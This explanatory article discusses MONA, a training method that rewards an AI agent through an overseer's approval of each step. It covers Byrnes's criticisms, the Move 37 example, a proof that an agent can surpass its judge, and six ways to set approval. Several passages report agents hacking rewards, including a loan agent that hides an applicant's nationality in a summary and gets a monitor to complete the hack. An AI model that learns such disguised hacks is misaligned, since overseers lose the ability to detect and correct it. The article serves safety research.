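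Byrnes next considers an AI that asks for information. While designing a laser sensor for cars, it says it is unsure about a safety rule and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the AI already knows the rule. They can check whether they would be unsure themselves, but they and the AI know different things. So training rewards requests that would seem useful to someone in the AI's position, even if the AI already knows the answer. Outcome rewards that count costs avoid this problem, because a needless purchase lowers the return even if nobody knows it was needless.

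Finally, the AI won't learn to take actions that are good for reasons people can't follow. Byrnes concludes that a very advanced AI could lose so much ability that it couldn't do anything significant.

His argument assumed that advanced AI would learn roughly as a human brain does, and he said it might not apply to language models. He thought the tax on the AI systems of 2023 might be zero or negative, because they weren't very good at working things out. He also worried that all his complaints had good answers he hadn't found.

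When Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA in January 2025, Byrnes asked whether it was the idea he had criticised. A team member said it was, and he later added the name MONA to his essay's title. In July 2025, in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he still rejected MONA, mainly because he thought it gives up too much ability, and referred readers to the same arguments. He also wrote that RLHF already resembles MONA in some ways, which limits long-term power-seeking. Training on automatically checked answers shares some of these features, but he thinks it may lose them as researchers keep giving up safety for ability.

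### What the overseer can be allowed to see

In the discussion below the announcement by Farquhar and colleagues, a member of the team responded to a related worry, that an agent using a computer would learn to take actions that look good but accomplish nothing. If the agent were booking a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on "Menu" instead of "Book". But the overseer sees everything the agent has done so far, so they should then approve of going back, and are unlikely to repeat the mistake immediately. The agent would therefore be inefficient but not useless.

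The same reply recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This relaxes the rule against using results by only one step and would catch many simple errors.

Another reply suggested having AI systems debate which of two possible steps is better, with a person deciding who is right. The person should also mark down any leap they can't follow, even a correct one, and favour several smaller steps that reach the same conclusion. The agent can then still reach its conclusion, but it needs more steps. This fails if no series of steps that the person can follow leads to that conclusion.

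These replies work best when steps are frequent, take few resources and are easy to undo. The question about bolts is harder, because a complete record of the project doesn't give the overseer the understanding the agent gained by doing the work. An AI assistant could explain the record, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough. The replies also don't solve the problem of the $225 standard, because a record of past actions doesn't show what the agent knows.

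One commenter asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. The team member declined to speculate about companies' reasons, but said that MONA often lowers the measured reward and that there wasn't much serious reward hacking to prevent at the time. The paper also advises against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. It recommends improving monitoring first, and using MONA in special cases where developers can't tolerate even rare failures that the agent has learned to disguise.

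### Move 37

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Byrnes recalls experts saying that their teachers would have slapped their wrists for moves in AlphaGo's style.

An overseer who rated AlphaGo's Move 37 before seeing how the game went would have given it a low mark. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to produce the move. Ordinary training can find such a move because it rewards winning, whatever anyone thinks of the move. Using MONA in Go would clearly sacrifice ability for no gain, since the rules determine exactly who has won.

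Most jobs don't have such an exact measure. When a strategy looks bad to experts but scores well, it may be a discovery, or it may exploit a fault in the measure. MONA gives the agent no reason to learn either kind, while ordinary training reinforces both. Suppose that nine in ten such strategies are discoveries worth 10 points each, and the tenth is a hidden hack that does 50 points of damage. Accepting them all gains an average of 4 points per strategy. If the hack does 200 points of damage instead, accepting them all loses an average of 11. Farquhar and colleagues expect the damage to grow with the ability of AI systems, so they think giving up the discoveries to avoid the hacks is probably worthwhile only for systems far more capable than people.

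An agent could also explain an unfamiliar move before the overseer rates it. For example, a Go program might change an expert's mind by showing the sequence of play that makes the move strong. This recovers some of the lost ability, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, since a persuasive explanation can also get a bad move approved.

### Why an agent can surpass its judge

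Christiano's agent, Arthur, could make no better decisions than the weaker of himself and his overseer. But an overseer can often recognise a good action without being able to come up with it. Suppose a novelist comes up with a good plot twist in one attempt out of ten, but always recognises a good twist when she sees it. An agent that imitates her will succeed equally often. An agent that makes 30 such attempts and submits the one she would like best has a 96% chance of finding a good twist.

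Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this for long tasks. Let $\mu$ be an expert's policy and $V^\mu$ its value function. The overseer's approval of an action is the discounted value, for the expert, of the state that the action leads to. The agent's immediate reward and approval then add up, on average, to

$$R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s')] = Q^\mu(s,a).$$

A MONA agent with perfect training takes the action with the highest $Q^\mu$ in every state. Its policy $\pi$ provably satisfies $V^\pi(s) \ge V^\mu(s)$ in every state, so the agent does at least as well as the expert.

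To prove it, note that $V^\mu(s)$ is the average of $Q^\mu(s,a)$ over the actions the expert might take. The highest value can't be below the average, so the agent's action has an advantage of at least zero over the expert's usual choice:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1}) - V^\mu(s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\big] \ge 0.$$

As in potential-based shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential, the discounted sum of these advantages is the difference between the two policies' returns:

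$$V^\pi(s_0) - V^\mu(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] \ge 0.$$

The gains can add up over a long task. If each of an agent's choices is worth 0.1 points more than the expert's, and there is no discounting, the agent finishes 20 points ahead after 200 steps.

However, each rating assumes that the expert will take over after the current action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe the result as a one-step improvement over the expert, compared with a zero-step improvement for imitation. An invented Go position shows what this leaves out. A player chooses between a familiar and an unusual move, and then chooses a follow-up. The chances of winning are:

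| Move | With the expert's follow-up | With the best follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 60% |
| Unusual | 40% | 80% |

The expert plays the familiar move and wins 50% of the time. The agent also prefers the familiar move, because it is rated 50% and the alternative 40%. The agent then finds the best follow-up, which the expert can recognise but wouldn't have thought of, and wins 60% of the time. This is better than the expert, as the theorem guarantees, but well short of 80%.

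The expert's ratings are correct here, since the unusual move is worse for someone who doesn't know how to continue. So an overseer might reject a move like Move 37 even with perfect knowledge of the expert's chances, because the move's strength depends on later moves that the expert wouldn't play.

A second round of training could use the new agent's values as approval. The unusual move would then get a rating of 80%, and the next agent would play it. Repeating this is one way to reach the best policy. But after a few rounds, the overseer would have to know how well an agent plays even though they may not understand its methods. Measuring this from the agent's results would make approval depend on outcomes again.

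The guarantee also assumes that the approval matches the expert's values exactly. Sun and colleagues' bounds show that errors in the approval can greatly reduce a one-step agent's performance. The guarantee covers only the measured reward, and the agent can surpass the expert on that measure by taking an action that immediately adds undeserved points.

Experiments provide a little evidence that an agent can surpass its judge. In the loan task, the same language model served as agent and monitor, and the MONA team reports that the agent's true performance rose during training. They add that the reward also depended on whether each loan decision was correct, so some of the feedback didn't come from a model. The comparison is less informative in the programming task because the researchers told the agent, but not the grader, to be a bad programmer.

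### Six ways to set approval

Designers can recover some of the lost ability by changing where approval comes from. The scale that Farquhar and colleagues describe, from rewarding actions to rewarding outcomes, has six methods, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer sets approval | What the agent can learn | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the action would help them finish the job their own way | Steps in plans that the overseer could carry out | The agent gains only from steps that fit the overseer's plan |
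| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Steps whose use the overseer can see, even in plans they couldn't make | The overseer still has to see why each step helps |
| Asks a more powerful predictor | Steps that only the predictor understands | The predictor has to understand the step, but may not share the overseer's aims |
| Finishes the job themselves, in a simulator or in reality | Steps that turn out to work in the overseer's hands | No reward for hacks that the overseer is very unlikely to complete |
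| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Almost anything that works in the simulator | No reward for exploiting features that the simulator lacks |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | Whatever ordinary training would teach | None |

The first method may be too cautious, because the overseer has to be able to complete the whole plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments.

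With the third method, the overseer could commission a research team or open a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well the agent will do. Either can take much longer than the agent did, because the ratings are needed only for training. But in the loan task, traders might notice the applicant's nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. Nobody would have to tell the overseer that the reward came from a hack, so the overseer would approve of the summary and reinforce the hack without understanding it.

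The fourth method replaces prediction with a test, so it can reveal useful steps that nobody expected to work. It also gives the agent a reason to nudge the overseer into completing a hack, as the loan agent did with the frozen model that made decisions from its summaries. The fifth method rewards plans that only the agent could complete, and Farquhar and colleagues say designers might as well use ordinary training inside the simulator.

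The invented Go position shows which methods recover the lost ability. Under the first method, an expert rates the unusual move at 40%. Under the second, the expert could rate it at 80%, but only after seeing how a stronger player would continue. Under the third, a stronger program could see this. Under the fourth, the expert plays on and wins only 40% of the time. Under the fifth, the agent plays on and wins 80% of the time, so the move earns approval even if nobody understands it. The sixth method adds nothing because a program can simulate Go perfectly.

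In Go, this is harmless because the rules determine who won. In the loan task, the same change would let a hidden code earn approval. Unless the measure of success is reliable, a method that can reward plans nobody understands can reward hacks as well as good plans.

One commenter on MONA suggested recovering ability another way, by letting a weaker, more trusted model judge a stronger model's advice and learn from the results which advice to follow. A MONA team member replied that the weaker model would learn to accept whatever advice led to high rewards, and would stop being a constraint. The commenter answered that a small amount of such training might be a useful compromise. The team member thought it might be worth trying if MONA without it performed badly, but saw no strong reason to expect it to be safe.

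### Approval from a trained model

In the box-pushing world, MONA's approval came from the best policy for the correct reward. A real overseer doesn't have that policy, so Heath tried learning the approval from examples instead. One simple model estimated the probability that an action came from a run with the intended behaviour, and another estimated the probability that it came from a run with the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

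The best learned-approval run never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. Heath attributes the shortfall to too little training. The learned-approval runs lasted 768 to 3,072 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. The best run had 1,536 steps, enough for only about 30 full-length episodes.

The absence of hacking therefore isn't strong evidence of safety. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and the approval may have been too weak to teach it anything coherent. With longer training, the agent might have learned either the task or the hack. Most settings had only one run, and all the experiments used the box-pushing world.

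Heath's approval models also needed examples of both intended behaviour and hacking. In a small grid, a program can label these automatically. MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise a hack, so a harder test would require training the approval model without such labels.
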